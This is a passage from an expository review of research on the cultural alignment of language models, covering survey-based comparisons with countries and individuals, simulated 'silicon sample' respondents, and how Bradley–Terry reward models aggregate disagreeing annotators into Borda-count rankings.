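Japanese users got more individualist advice than Indian users. Japan's gap is negative because its survey figure is so high, and that figure is doubtful. On the question matched to the two marriage dilemmas, Nigeria has 1.00 and Japan has 5.00. According to the audit, such values mean that a country's average lies at the very end of the answer scale, which would require practically every Nigerian respondent to have given one extreme answer and practically every Japanese respondent the other. More likely, the figures were rescaled so that the lowest national average became 1 and the highest became 5. In that case, the survey figure gives a country's position relative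 to other countries, while the rating describes how individualist a piece of advice reads. The difference between them then has no clear meaning, and its sign can change with the set of countries.

Comparing ratings with other ratings is safer. The prompts for Nigeria were all in English, so two versions differed only in the sentence naming the country. Adding that sentence lowered the average rating from 4.17 to about 3.78. The judge models knew in both cases that the user was Nigerian, so this knowledge cannot explain the drop. The advice did become less individualist, at least by the judges' ratings, when the user mentioned being from Nigeria.

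### A divided country

Even on a common scale, an average can hide the people behind it. Suppose half the citizens of a country answer 1 to a five-point question and half answer 5. The national average is 3, an answer that nobody gave. Two models, one answering 3 and the other 5, then compare with this country as follows:

| Model's answer | Distance from national average | Average distance from citizens | Citizens with the same answer |
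|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | None |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | Half |

A study that compares averages would report perfect alignment for the first model. But the two models are, on average, equally far from individual citizens, and the second gives the same answer as more of them. Comparing averages also could not distinguish this country from a neighbouring one where everybody answers 3, because both have the same average.

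A third model might answer 1 in half its runs and 5 in the other half. Its average would also be 3. Unlike the first model, it would reproduce the country's distribution of answers, but any one user would still get the answer of only one camp.

At Ghent University, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with individual people. They used the 50,116 respondents of the 2023–24 European Social Survey, who live in 29 European countries and Israel. They put the survey's questions on values and opinions to each model 20 times, without a persona, and took its most frequent answer. For each person and model, they then calculated

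agreement = average over questions of [1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ length of scale]

Average agreement ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 across models. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large scored highest, and Wightman and colleagues describe both as tending to choose the middle of the scale. When opinion is spread evenly, the midpoint has the smallest average distance from everyone's answers, so a model that favors the middle may score well without matching anyone's opinion. The researchers tested a hypothetical model that always picks the midpoint and found that it could not account for the main differences between groups. When they resampled the models' answers, the overall scores varied, and they conclude that a specific score "does not carry much meaning", but the differences between groups of people were stable.

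Those differences are modest. Swedes agreed with the models most and Bulgarians least, a gap of 0.09. People living comfortably on their household income were about 0.04 above those finding it very difficult to get by, and better-educated people were also closer to the models. Reweighting the samples to give every country the same social make-up barely reduced the differences between countries, so those differences do not simply reflect how many graduates or churchgoers each country has.

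In the study, country and 15 social characteristics predicted between 28% and 43% of the variance in people's agreement with a model, which reduces the typical error of a guess about one person by 15% to 24%. Country alone predicted between 7% and 28%, more than the 4.2% Hofstede found for single answers. This is partly because averaging over 45 items removes noise and partly because many of the items concern political topics such as climate policy and gay rights. On the 21 items about personal values, country predicted much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models, so how national a model's alignment appears depends on the questions asked.

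### Stability, extrapolation and steering

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind most of this research. The first is that a model's cultural alignment stays the same when the questions change only in form. They asked five models 180 opinion questions and varied whether the answer options were in ascending or descending order and whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes in format often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' answers (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

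The same instability appeared in a simulated hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models chose between the letters in 600 pairs. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of Hofstede's six dimensions. Asking them to judge as a career coach instead of a hiring manager or job applicant also changed their preferences on three dimensions.

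Khan and colleagues tested whether countries that are similar on a few cultural dimensions are similar overall. They sorted 65 countries into clusters using all six Hofstede dimensions, then using every smaller subset of them. With only one or two dimensions, the clusters matched the full ones hardly better than chance. This held for both the published human scores and the scores from models answering on behalf of the countries. The model result is harder to interpret because each of the five models answered for a different fifth of the countries, so differences between models are mixed with differences between countries. The human result still undermines a common inference. If two countries can be alike in individualism and differ in most other respects, an American level of individualism is poor evidence that a model's other values are American.

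In the steering test, Khan and his co-authors examined whether a model can take on a country's views when instructed to. They measured how far the models' answers were from those of 15 countries and divided this by the average distance between countries. The ratio was 6.14 with a prompt from earlier research and 1.94 with a prompt they optimised on half the questions. They conclude that people in other countries are a better guide to a nation's opinions than a model told to represent it.

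This comparison mixes levels of analysis, because each country's answers summarise many people while a model gives a single set of choices. A standard deviation of 0.114 between countries means that two countries typically differ by about 0.16 per question. If a citizen typically differs from the national average by 0.3, a little less than one step on a four-point scale, that citizen is nearly twice as far from their own country's average as two countries are from each other. The optimised prompt's ratio of 1.94 is therefore about what a real citizen would get. The ordinary prompt's ratio of 6.14 is much too large for this explanation, so that prompt clearly failed, but the optimised prompt may have produced answers as close to the country's average as an ordinary inhabitant's.

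Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between saving lives in different countries, and inferred that GPT-4o valued some nationalities more than others. In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o pairs of the same 11 countries with two answer scales. The model favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included it.

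This does not settle which format is right. A forced choice can bring out a slight leaning that a neutral option would hide, and training may have taught the model that neutrality is the acceptable reply. But a forced-choice ranking does not show whether the model would express any preference if it could decline. *CDEval* has the same limitation because all its questions offer two options, so a model without a leaning must still pick one.

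### Which conclusions follow

Comparing models with one another is sound if the items, wording, format and settings are the same and the differences exceed the variation between runs. This comparison does not involve countries, and its conclusion is about the models' answers. If one model endorses equal parental leave in nearly every run and another rarely does, they differ on that question, whatever the reason.

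Researchers can also compare a model's answers to one question with a country's distribution of answers. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) does this using population survey data. Suppose 60% of a country's adults say that most people can be trusted, and a model says so in 98 of 100 runs. The first figure is a share of people and the second a frequency of replies, but comparing them shows that the model gives one answer far more uniformly than the population does, without assuming anything about a trait called trust.

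To call a model individualist, a researcher would have to show that its answers are consistent across different individualism questions and formats. The researcher would also have to show that the answers reflect more than a tendency to agree, since Didenko and colleagues report that models tend to endorse both a statement and its opposite. GPT-4's scores in *CDEval* do not meet this standard, because they fall above one half on some topics and below it on others.

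Predicting a model's conduct from its survey score requires observations of that conduct. To learn how a model advises unhappy spouses, for example, a researcher can collect its advice to them, as Jeripity Venkata did, and then check whether the questionnaire would have predicted it.

Showing that a model suits a particular citizen requires data on that citizen. In the European figures, country and social position leave most of the variation in agreement unexplained. Agreement may also be the wrong criterion, because people do not always want advice from someone who shares their opinions. A better test would ask users from one country to rate the model's actual replies, and would report how much their ratings differ.

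### The descriptive defence

Researchers can reply that they never meant to attribute values to a model and that a cultural score is only a distance between two sets of answers. Some papers limit themselves to this claim. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) presents its benchmark as a descriptive comparison of the distributions of model outputs and human survey answers under controlled conditions. *Calibrated to Whom?* uses Hofstede's scores only as a benchmark for the direction and size of a difference between two countries, and warns against substituting a model's answers for the views of the groups it imitates.

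Tao and colleagues caution that a model's survey answers may not predict its behaviour in everyday use, but they also suggest that its leaning towards self-expression may cause users to convey more trust and more support for gender equality in their emails. This is a hypothesis, and their data contain no emails that could test it. Wang and colleagues give no such caution when they infer from two-option questions that GPT-4's wellness advice is relatively risk-averse. Masoud and colleagues recommend their test as an objective evaluation for people deploying a model, although the test's rankings were no better than chance.

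The defence also requires a real distance, which means the model and the country must be scored on the same scale. Tao and colleagues meet this requirement by applying the same weights to people's and models' answers. Wang and colleagues subtract a share of answers from an index with an arbitrary zero, so their result is not a distance. Luther and Brown use the same formula for both, but they derive its constant from the models, while the published country scores have their own constants. Adding another model to the study could therefore change the distance between a given model and a country, even if neither had changed.

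## Simulated survey respondents

Researchers also use persona prompts to simulate surveys. They have a model answer the questions as hundreds or thousands of described people, then pool the answers as if they came from an ordinary poll. The descriptions are usually based on real respondents, so researchers can check the simulation against both the group's results and each person's answers.

Lisa Argyle and colleagues popularised the method in 2023. They turned the demographic records of respondents to the American National Election Studies into short backstories and gave these to OpenAI's GPT-3. They called the result a "silicon sample" and reported that it reproduced the distribution of answers in demographic subgroups and the correlations among a set of political items.

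Simulated answers can match a survey's average and spread without matching individual respondents. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) points out that shuffling the predictions for one question among the respondents leaves both unchanged, even though the predictions now belong to the wrong people. Of the 52 studies the paper reviewed, 35 tested only whether the averages matched, and six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions.

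### A test in 30 countries

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, checked both levels with the same respondents. The data came from the European Social Survey, with 685 people from each of 30 countries and 42 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and well-being. Two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), answered for these people. For each question, Wang correlated the 30 simulated country averages with the real ones. With Qwen, which did better, the median correlations were:

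| Source of the country averages | Median correlation with the real averages |
|---|---|
| Model given gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| The same, plus the country's name | 0.52 |
| Model given only the country's name | 0.52 |
| Model given the full profile of 20 facts | 0.44 |
| Average of neighbouring countries, no model | 0.55 |

The country's name accounted for practically all of the accuracy. The other facts in the full profile, such as education, income and political orientation, did not help, and some made the ranking worse.

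Putting all 1,260 country averages into a single calculation inflates the correlation for the full profile from 0.44 to 0.82. This happens because questions with a scale from 0 to 10 have higher averages than questions with a scale from 1 to 4 in both the survey and the simulation, regardless of country.

Survey data from nearby countries predicted the ranking of countries about as well as the model did when given only each country's name. In estimating the averages themselves, the nearby-country data had a typical error of 5.6% of the scale, compared with 18% for the model with full profiles, and was closer on 41 of the 42 questions. A researcher who already had such data would therefore have lost accuracy by using this model instead.

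The simulation barely predicted individuals' answers. Within a country, the median correlation between simulated and real answers was no higher than 0.03 for either model, whether the prompt said "you are this person" or asked what such a person would say. Llama often failed to answer in the required form under the second wording, so the comparison between wordings rests on Qwen. An ordinary regression on five demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.21, so the profiles contained usable information. When Wang reran the simulation, 95% of Qwen's within-country variance was random variation between runs.

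Accuracy on a country's average answers also did not indicate accuracy on its individual respondents. Qwen reproduced the pattern of average answers across the 42 questions better for Switzerland than for Israel, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.75. Yet the individual correlations averaged 0.01 in Switzerland and 0.08 in Israel.

To test whether the model responded to the country named, Wang gave every respondent a wrong country and left the rest of the profile unchanged. On the 29 questions where a higher number meant more of what the question asked about, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with the wrong one. The wrong name lowered the correlation more than removing the name did, so the model was not ignoring it. But the model did not simply answer as the named country would, since the simulated averages matched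 that country hardly better than the real one. The rest of the profile still gave some clues to the real country. A classifier given profiles without a country name picked the right country 29% of the time, against 3% by chance.

The other test concerned answer format. Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions, most severely (−0.82) on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On ten of the 11, the numbers ran against the direction of the question, so a low number could mean agreement. Survey respondents saw labels explaining this, but the prompt gave only a range such as "1-5". Wang then repeated the test for 22 questions with the two ends of the scale described in words. Adding the country's name had made the ranking worse on the reversed questions when the prompt gave only numbers, but with the descriptions it improved the ranking on eight of the ten in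 the main comparison. The model had associated the countries with roughly the right attitudes but used the scale the wrong way round, which is a failure of measurement invariance between people and model.

Two models of this size can't represent current commercial systems, which are much larger. A larger model may handle unlabelled scales correctly and have more accurate information about countries. Wang's prompts were all in English, which may also have hurt the results. The near-zero individual correlations probably understate what larger models can achieve. In data that Ahn and colleagues analysed, GPT-4.1 explained 2.2% of the differences between people when it had only their demographics. This is a correlation of about 0.15, which is better than 0.03 but still low.

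### How much of a person a model captures

Ahn and colleagues used four public datasets, one of them with over 400,000 participants (55,751 in the main analysis). They split every answer into two parts:

answer = average answer to the question + this person's deviation from it

A model can score well on most measures of accuracy just by predicting the average. They therefore compared each model with a baseline that predicts the average answer of other participants for everyone, and separately calculated how much of the variance in people's deviations the model explained. The accuracy scores run from 0 to 100, and their definition differs from row to row:

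| Dataset | Accuracy of model | Accuracy of baseline | Deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy (GPT-4.1) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 (GPT-4.1-mini) | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American election survey (GPT-3) | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, the largest (fine-tuned Qwen) | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The baseline won every time, including against Argyle's own GPT-3 predictions.

People sometimes answer the same question differently on another day, which limits how well their answers can be predicted. In Twin-2K-500, about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variance in their deviations persisted. No predictor could be expected to explain more than that, and the model's 5.3% is about 9% of that limit. The limit comes from this dataset alone, so it doesn't show how close the models came in the other three.

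Of the 61.2 percentage points of persistent variance, only 6.4 came from some people giving higher answers than others across all questions. The other 54.8 came from deviations specific to a question, as when an otherwise typical person strongly dislikes a certain policy. A profile can help predict such a deviation only if it contains relevant information. The model's predictions captured question-specific deviations amounting to 13.4% of the variance on ten questions about support for policies, but 0.4% on 29 other questions.

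More detailed profiles helped somewhat. In the Megastudy, giving the model a person's full record of earlier survey answers instead of only demographics raised the share explained from 2.2% to 4.4%. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1 with the same record. A regression also trained on other participants' answers to the question explained 9%, so the record contained more information than the language models extracted.

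### Agreement with individuals and the spread of answers

Improving predictions for individuals can make the simulated population less accurate. Suppose 70 of 100 people answer yes to a question, and nothing in their profiles distinguishes them from the 30 who answer no. Predicting yes for everyone is correct 70 times, which is the best anyone can do, but the simulated population is unanimous. Predicting yes for 70 people chosen at random gives the right distribution, but on average only 58 predictions are correct (49 of the yes answers and 9 of the no answers).

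Conventional statistical methods have the same difficulty. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) compared four language models with standard machine learning at predicting Europeans' attitudes to AI. The standard methods, trained on real answers, predicted individuals best, but their predictions varied much less than the answers did. Conversely, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions in the Megastudy from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but reduced the question-specific variance it captured from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points, according to Ahn and colleagues.

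Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, found a conflict between the two goals with a measure that does not reward predicting the commonest answer. They had three models predict how 340 Americans had answered two questions about vaccines, and measured agreement with weighted kappa, which in their version is

kappa = 1 − mean squared error ÷ (variance of predictions + variance of answers + squared difference between the two averages)

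Predicting the same answer for everyone makes the fraction 1 and kappa 0. But kappa can rise even when the errors don't shrink, because the denominator grows when the predictions vary more or their average is further from the real one.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted answers to a question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, changing from a casual prompt to one styled as a formal survey record raised its kappa by 0.046 on average, although its mean squared error grew slightly. Its predicted distribution also moved further from the real one, by 0.036 steps on a three-step scale. The shift was small, but it recurred with two other formal wordings.

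The conflict is not inevitable. The same change improved the distribution for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and 15 of the 17 clear effects that Huang and Lee found on the distributions were improvements. On the other question, whether vaccines are safe, the choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Of the actual respondents, 4% disagreed that vaccines are safe, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 34% and GPT-5.4-mini predicted 0%.

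### How opinions go together

A simulation can match the average and spread of answers to every survey question and still get the relationships between answers wrong. Suppose half of a country supports a carbon tax and half supports stricter gun laws. The same people could hold both views, or the two opinions could be unrelated. The results for each question would be identical in both cases, but the country's politics would be very different.

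In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated respondents reproduce the correlations between survey answers. They used questions from the World Values Survey and simulated ten groups, such as women, Germans and conservatives. They did this both with persona prompts for the small model Phi-3 and with versions of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group. They calculated the correlation between every pair of questions across the ten groups, then measured how closely the simulated correlations matched the real ones. Persona prompts scored 0.158 and fine-tuning 0.090, while two random halves of the real survey agreed at 0.999. Fine-tuning matched the answers to single questions better, so a researcher who checked only those answers would have chosen the method that was worse at reproducing the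 correlations.

This calculation uses the averages of ten overlapping groups as its cases, so its results, like Robinson's correlations across states, do not show how opinions combine within a person.

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) compared simulated individual respondents with real ones in three American surveys. The simulated respondents followed their party's line much more closely than real Democrats and Republicans do. Their opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real respondents' opinions, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance.

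GPT-6.1-Sol, the only large commercial model of the three, produced the most extreme results, so greater capability evidently does not fix the problem. But unlike the other two models, it answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, and having its earlier answers in context may have made the later ones more consistent.

The usual remedies are a higher temperature, an instruction to avoid stereotypes, or a longer backstory. They reduce the correlations, but mostly by adding noise, which weakens every correlation. With these remedies, Qwen's personas were only 33% to 59% as consistent as people when they answered the same question twice. Bang and his co-authors instead gave each persona fixed disagreements with its party on particular issues, with more disagreements for personas who follow politics less. At a human level of consistency, this brought the correlations closer to those among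 real people, though they still didn't match.

Inflated correlations can lead to false findings. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 language models complete questionnaires for Lithuanian employees about organisational change, engagement and performance at work. The models usually got the direction of the relationships right, but they produced significant indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third, on four of seven paths where the human data showed none. The best language model scored 0.81 overall for resemblance to human data, slightly below the 0.82 scored by a purely statistical model fitted to other employees' answers.

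### Differences between groups and totals that do not add up

Bang and colleagues found that models exaggerate the differences between parties, but models understate the differences between societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro how people in 90 societies would rate 150 everyday scenarios, each combining a behaviour such as talking or flirting with a situation. The models estimated each society's average directly instead of playing individual respondents. Their estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real averages did.

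The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more permissive. The correlation between estimated and real averages across societies averaged between 0.23 and 0.33 when calculated separately for each scenario. The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Asking in the local language helped modestly. Within a society, the models spread their ratings of different scenarios more widely than people did, so they had no general tendency to give similar numbers. A researcher therefore cannot correct a simulation by multiplying all its differences by a single factor.

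When real demographic groups differ only slightly, a poor simulation can also look accurate. In *Population Fidelity* (2026), a baseline that gave every group the average of the whole survey was at least as accurate as the models in 157 of 164 combinations of model run and answering mode, although it contains no information about how the groups differ.

Asking a model for a group's average directly can give a different result from simulating the group's parts. The model's answers need not satisfy the accounting identity behind ecological inference, which requires the subgroups of a real population to add up to the whole. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) gives the example of a model that, in separate requests, reports 100 Black men, 102 other men and 300 men in total.

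In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answers about subgroups add up to its answer about the whole population. They divided populations into ever smaller subgroups, asked current commercial models about each one, and added up the answers. The totals often differed from the models' direct answers about the whole population and were often closer to the human data, a pattern Wolf and colleagues call the macro fallacy. A model's answers about subgroups can thus contain better information than it uses when asked about the whole population. Anyone who reports "the model's estimate for Americans" has to say whether it came from asking directly or from adding up subgroup answers.

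Such mismatches may arise partly because models pull their estimates towards a typical value. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) shows this with the populations of American census areas, where a tenfold difference between small areas became about a fourfold difference in GPT-6.1-Sol's answers. If every small area gets a similar estimate, the estimates for a district with five areas add up to much more than those for a district with two, even when the districts' real populations are equal. Opinions may behave differently, but if a model pulls each subgroup's estimate towards the middle separately, the estimates can fail to add up for the same reason.

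### Experiments and interviews

Simulations have done better at predicting the results of experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that GPT-4 could predict the effects in 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples. According to Huang and Lee, such simulations are about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of thousands of lay people.

Experiments are in one respect easier for a model to predict than polls. An experiment's effect is the difference between two groups treated differently, so an error that affects both groups equally cancels out. A model that overstates everyone's support for a policy by ten points can still correctly predict that an argument raises support by three points.

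Simulated respondents can overstate the size of an effect. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) cites research in which simulated effects correlated substantially with human ones but were larger. Narrow distributions of simulated answers make this worse when researchers report standardized effects, which are differences divided by the standard deviation of the answers. A half-point difference is a standardized effect of 0.4 if people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, but 2 if the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.25.

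Training a model on human data can reduce the problem. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* introduces Chiron, which its developers trained partly on virtual respondents whose answers matched the published averages and spreads of real experiments. On experiments outside its training data, its standardized effects were off by 0.22 on average, compared with 1.25 to 3.9 for leading general models. It also predicted 50% of individual answers and choices correctly, compared with 39% to 42% for the general models. Such gains do not always carry over to new studies. In Ahn and colleagues' largest dataset, one fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of people's deviations on studies it was trained on and 0.7% on others.

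The best-known positive result for individuals comes from Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built agents from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people. The agents reproduced the participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Their accuracy also varied less across racial and ideological groups than that of agents given only demographic information.

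An interview plausibly contains the question-specific information that a demographic profile lacks, but the 85% figure does not show how much of that information the agents used. In a similar evaluation of Twin-2K-500, predicting each participant's answers from the average answer of other people reached 92.6% of the participants' own consistency, while the language model reached 89%. The missing evidence is how well the interview agents predict each person's differences from the average.

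### What each use requires

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues recommend testing a simulated sample for the property its users need, and advise against combining the tests into one score. In their data, several models ranked age and education groups in roughly the right order but got the level of their attitudes wrong. Such results would be good enough for some purposes but useless for others.

| Use | What the simulation has to reproduce | A comparison it should beat |
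|---|---|---|
| Ranking countries or groups | The order of their averages on each question | Data from similar countries |
| Estimating public support | The average itself | An earlier or neighbouring survey |
| Studying how divided people are | The full distribution of answers | A statistical model of the same data |
| Studying how attitudes are related | The correlations across persons, and their size | The same, fitted to other respondents |
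| Predicting the result of an experiment | The difference between conditions | Forecasts by people |
| Standing in for one person | That person's deviations from the average | The average answer of other people |

All of these tests require human answers, and success on old questions only makes success on similar new ones likely. For a population average there is a safer procedure, which *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* traces to established survey statistics. The researcher predicts an answer for everyone in the population, draws a random sample of real people, and corrects the predictions by the errors found in this sample:

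estimate = average prediction in the population + average of (answer − prediction) in the sample

If the predictions average 62% support for the policy and support in the sample is five points lower than predicted, the estimate is 57%. The random sample removes the model's bias, however large, but people who refuse to take part can still distort the result.

The model's contribution depends on how well it predicts individuals, even though the goal is a group average. If it predicted the same figure for everyone, the corrected estimate would equal the sample average. If it explains 5% of the differences between people, as in Twin-2K-500, the correction at best makes 950 interviews as precise as 1,000.

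## Reward models trained on annotators who disagree

Simulated respondents imitate a group after a model has been trained, but group data also enter during training, when developers adjust a model towards the responses that human annotators prefer. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The developers fit a reward model to the pooled choices of many annotators. The reward model gives each response a single number, called a reward, and the developers train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. Each reward reflects the choices of many people, who often disagree, even though it looks like one person's rating of the response.

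### A formula with one shared reward

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

chance that an annotator chooses A over B = exp(*r*(A)) ÷ [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward leaves these chances the same, and a single reward is meaningless without another to compare it with.

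The Bradley–Terry model uses one reward function for all annotators and treats their disagreement as chance, which has more effect when two responses are almost equally good. Suppose 55% of annotators choose A over B. Under the model, every annotator slightly favours A and would choose it 55 times in 100. The data would look the same if 55% of the annotators always chose A and the others always chose B. Telling these cases apart requires repeated choices by the same people, and pooled, anonymous data do not show who made which choice.

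Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company that trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families, so the chatbot says less about it. Most users benefit slightly, while poorer students lose advice they need to afford college. The reward model cannot take this into account because its input includes the responses but not the incomes of the people choosing between them.

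### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when annotators differ, the rewards from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled comparisons rank the responses in the order of their Borda counts. The Borda count is a voting rule that, apart from a change of scale, scores each response by its average win rate, which is the share of annotators who would choose it over another response, averaged over all the other responses.

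The proof is short. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. If a response won more often than its reward predicts, raising the reward would improve the fit. At the best fit, therefore, every response satisfies

average win rate predicted by the rewards = average win rate observed

If each response counts as tying with itself, its predicted average is the same increasing function of its reward for every response. So a response with a higher observed average must have a higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this version of the argument and traces the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

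The theorem requires that there are enough comparisons for the observed shares to equal the true ones, that annotators compare every pair equally often, and that the developer can set each response's reward independently of the others. A best fit must also exist. If a response wins every comparison, no best fit exists without a penalty for large rewards, because raising that response's reward always improves the fit. Developers therefore add a small penalty, which leaves the order unchanged.

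### A ranking that no annotator holds

Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. All annotators choose according to their rankings and compare every pair equally often. A wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the other responses, so its average win rate is 0.55. B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 0.725. C wins 45% of its comparisons with A and none with B, for an average of 0.225.

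The learned order is B, A, C. No annotator has this ranking, and it puts B above A although a majority prefers A. Solving the equations gives rewards of about 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C, which predict the following choices:

| Comparison | Annotators who choose the first response | Chance predicted by the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

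All three predictions are wrong, but each response's predicted chances have the right average. For example, A's predicted chances of 37% and 73% average 55%. The learned order is B, A, C whenever the first group makes up between one third and two thirds of the annotators, so the result does not depend on a close split.

Developers often replace the annotators' individual choices with the majority's choice before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so the same annotators now produce the order A, B, C, and the language model will learn to give a different response.

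Further training can also turn a narrow difference into a uniform habit. In the standard formulation, the ideal result is

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(*β* × reward)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and *β* is the strength of the training. B's reward exceeds A's by 0.53. With *β* = 1, training multiplies the odds of B against A by 1.7, but with *β* = 10 it multiplies them by about 200. A model that practically always answers B can therefore come from a pool in which most annotators prefer A.

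Suppose the annotators form three groups of equal size, which rank three responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Every response has an average win rate of one half, so the reward model gives all three the same reward. Someone reading the rewards would conclude that people do not care which response they get, although every annotator has a definite favourite.

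### Whether the disagreement is real

A reward model's single reward function would be a reasonable simplification if annotators disagreed mostly out of carelessness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Diverging Preferences*, using the individual annotations from two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. They found that 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

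The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and classified the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one case, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators disagreed over a 356-word reply and a 53-word one. Other common causes were formatting, taste in creative writing, and ambiguous prompts. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

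The researchers made these classifications by their own judgment, and they agreed with one another only moderately. They did not ask the annotators for their reasons or have them judge the same pairs again, so some choices may well have been careless. But in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, which random slips between two nearly equal responses would seldom produce.

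A reward model could show that annotators disagree by giving the two responses similar rewards. Zhang and colleagues tested this on reward models they had trained and two large ones made by others. They measured how well the gap between rewards distinguished pairs that strongly divided annotators from pairs on which annotators agreed, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every model that gives a single reward scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so a small gap was, if anything, slightly more common when annotators agreed. Training on every annotation instead of the majority's choice did not help.

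Language models that act as judges in benchmarks have the same weakness. In MultiPref, the judge declared a winner in 74% of pairs where annotators disagreed and 73% of pairs where they agreed. Zhang and colleagues also looked at the 50 most divisive prompts in the WildBench benchmark. In 21 of these, the disagreement was over whether to comply with a request or refuse it, and the judge always preferred compliance. A model that refuses whenever some users would want it to would lose points for this policy, even though people are divided about it.

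### The reward depends on which responses people compare

The Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the comparison. If the annotators in the first example compare only A and B, A wins with 55%. Adding C puts B ahead, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. C could be a copy of B with a spelling mistake, which everyone ranks just below B. The copy helps B because B beats it every time, while A beats it only 55% of the time.

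The rewards also depend on how often each response appears in the comparisons. Suppose developers draw the two responses for each comparison at random from a large stock. With the same two groups of annotators, B gets a higher reward than A if C makes up more than a tenth of the stock, and a lower reward if C makes up less. The rewards therefore have two reference populations, the annotators and the stock of responses. Language models usually generate the stock, and they may produce many versions of one answer and few of another for reasons unrelated to human preferences.

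Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard method of fitting reward models is sensitive to near-duplicates even when annotators hardly distinguish between them. In their demonstration, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator, who gave different weight to food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original descriptions gave the highest average reward to those about romance. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, the ones about art received the highest average. The annotators were simulated, but that matters little because the demonstration tests the fitting method. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show how often near-duplicates change the result in practice.

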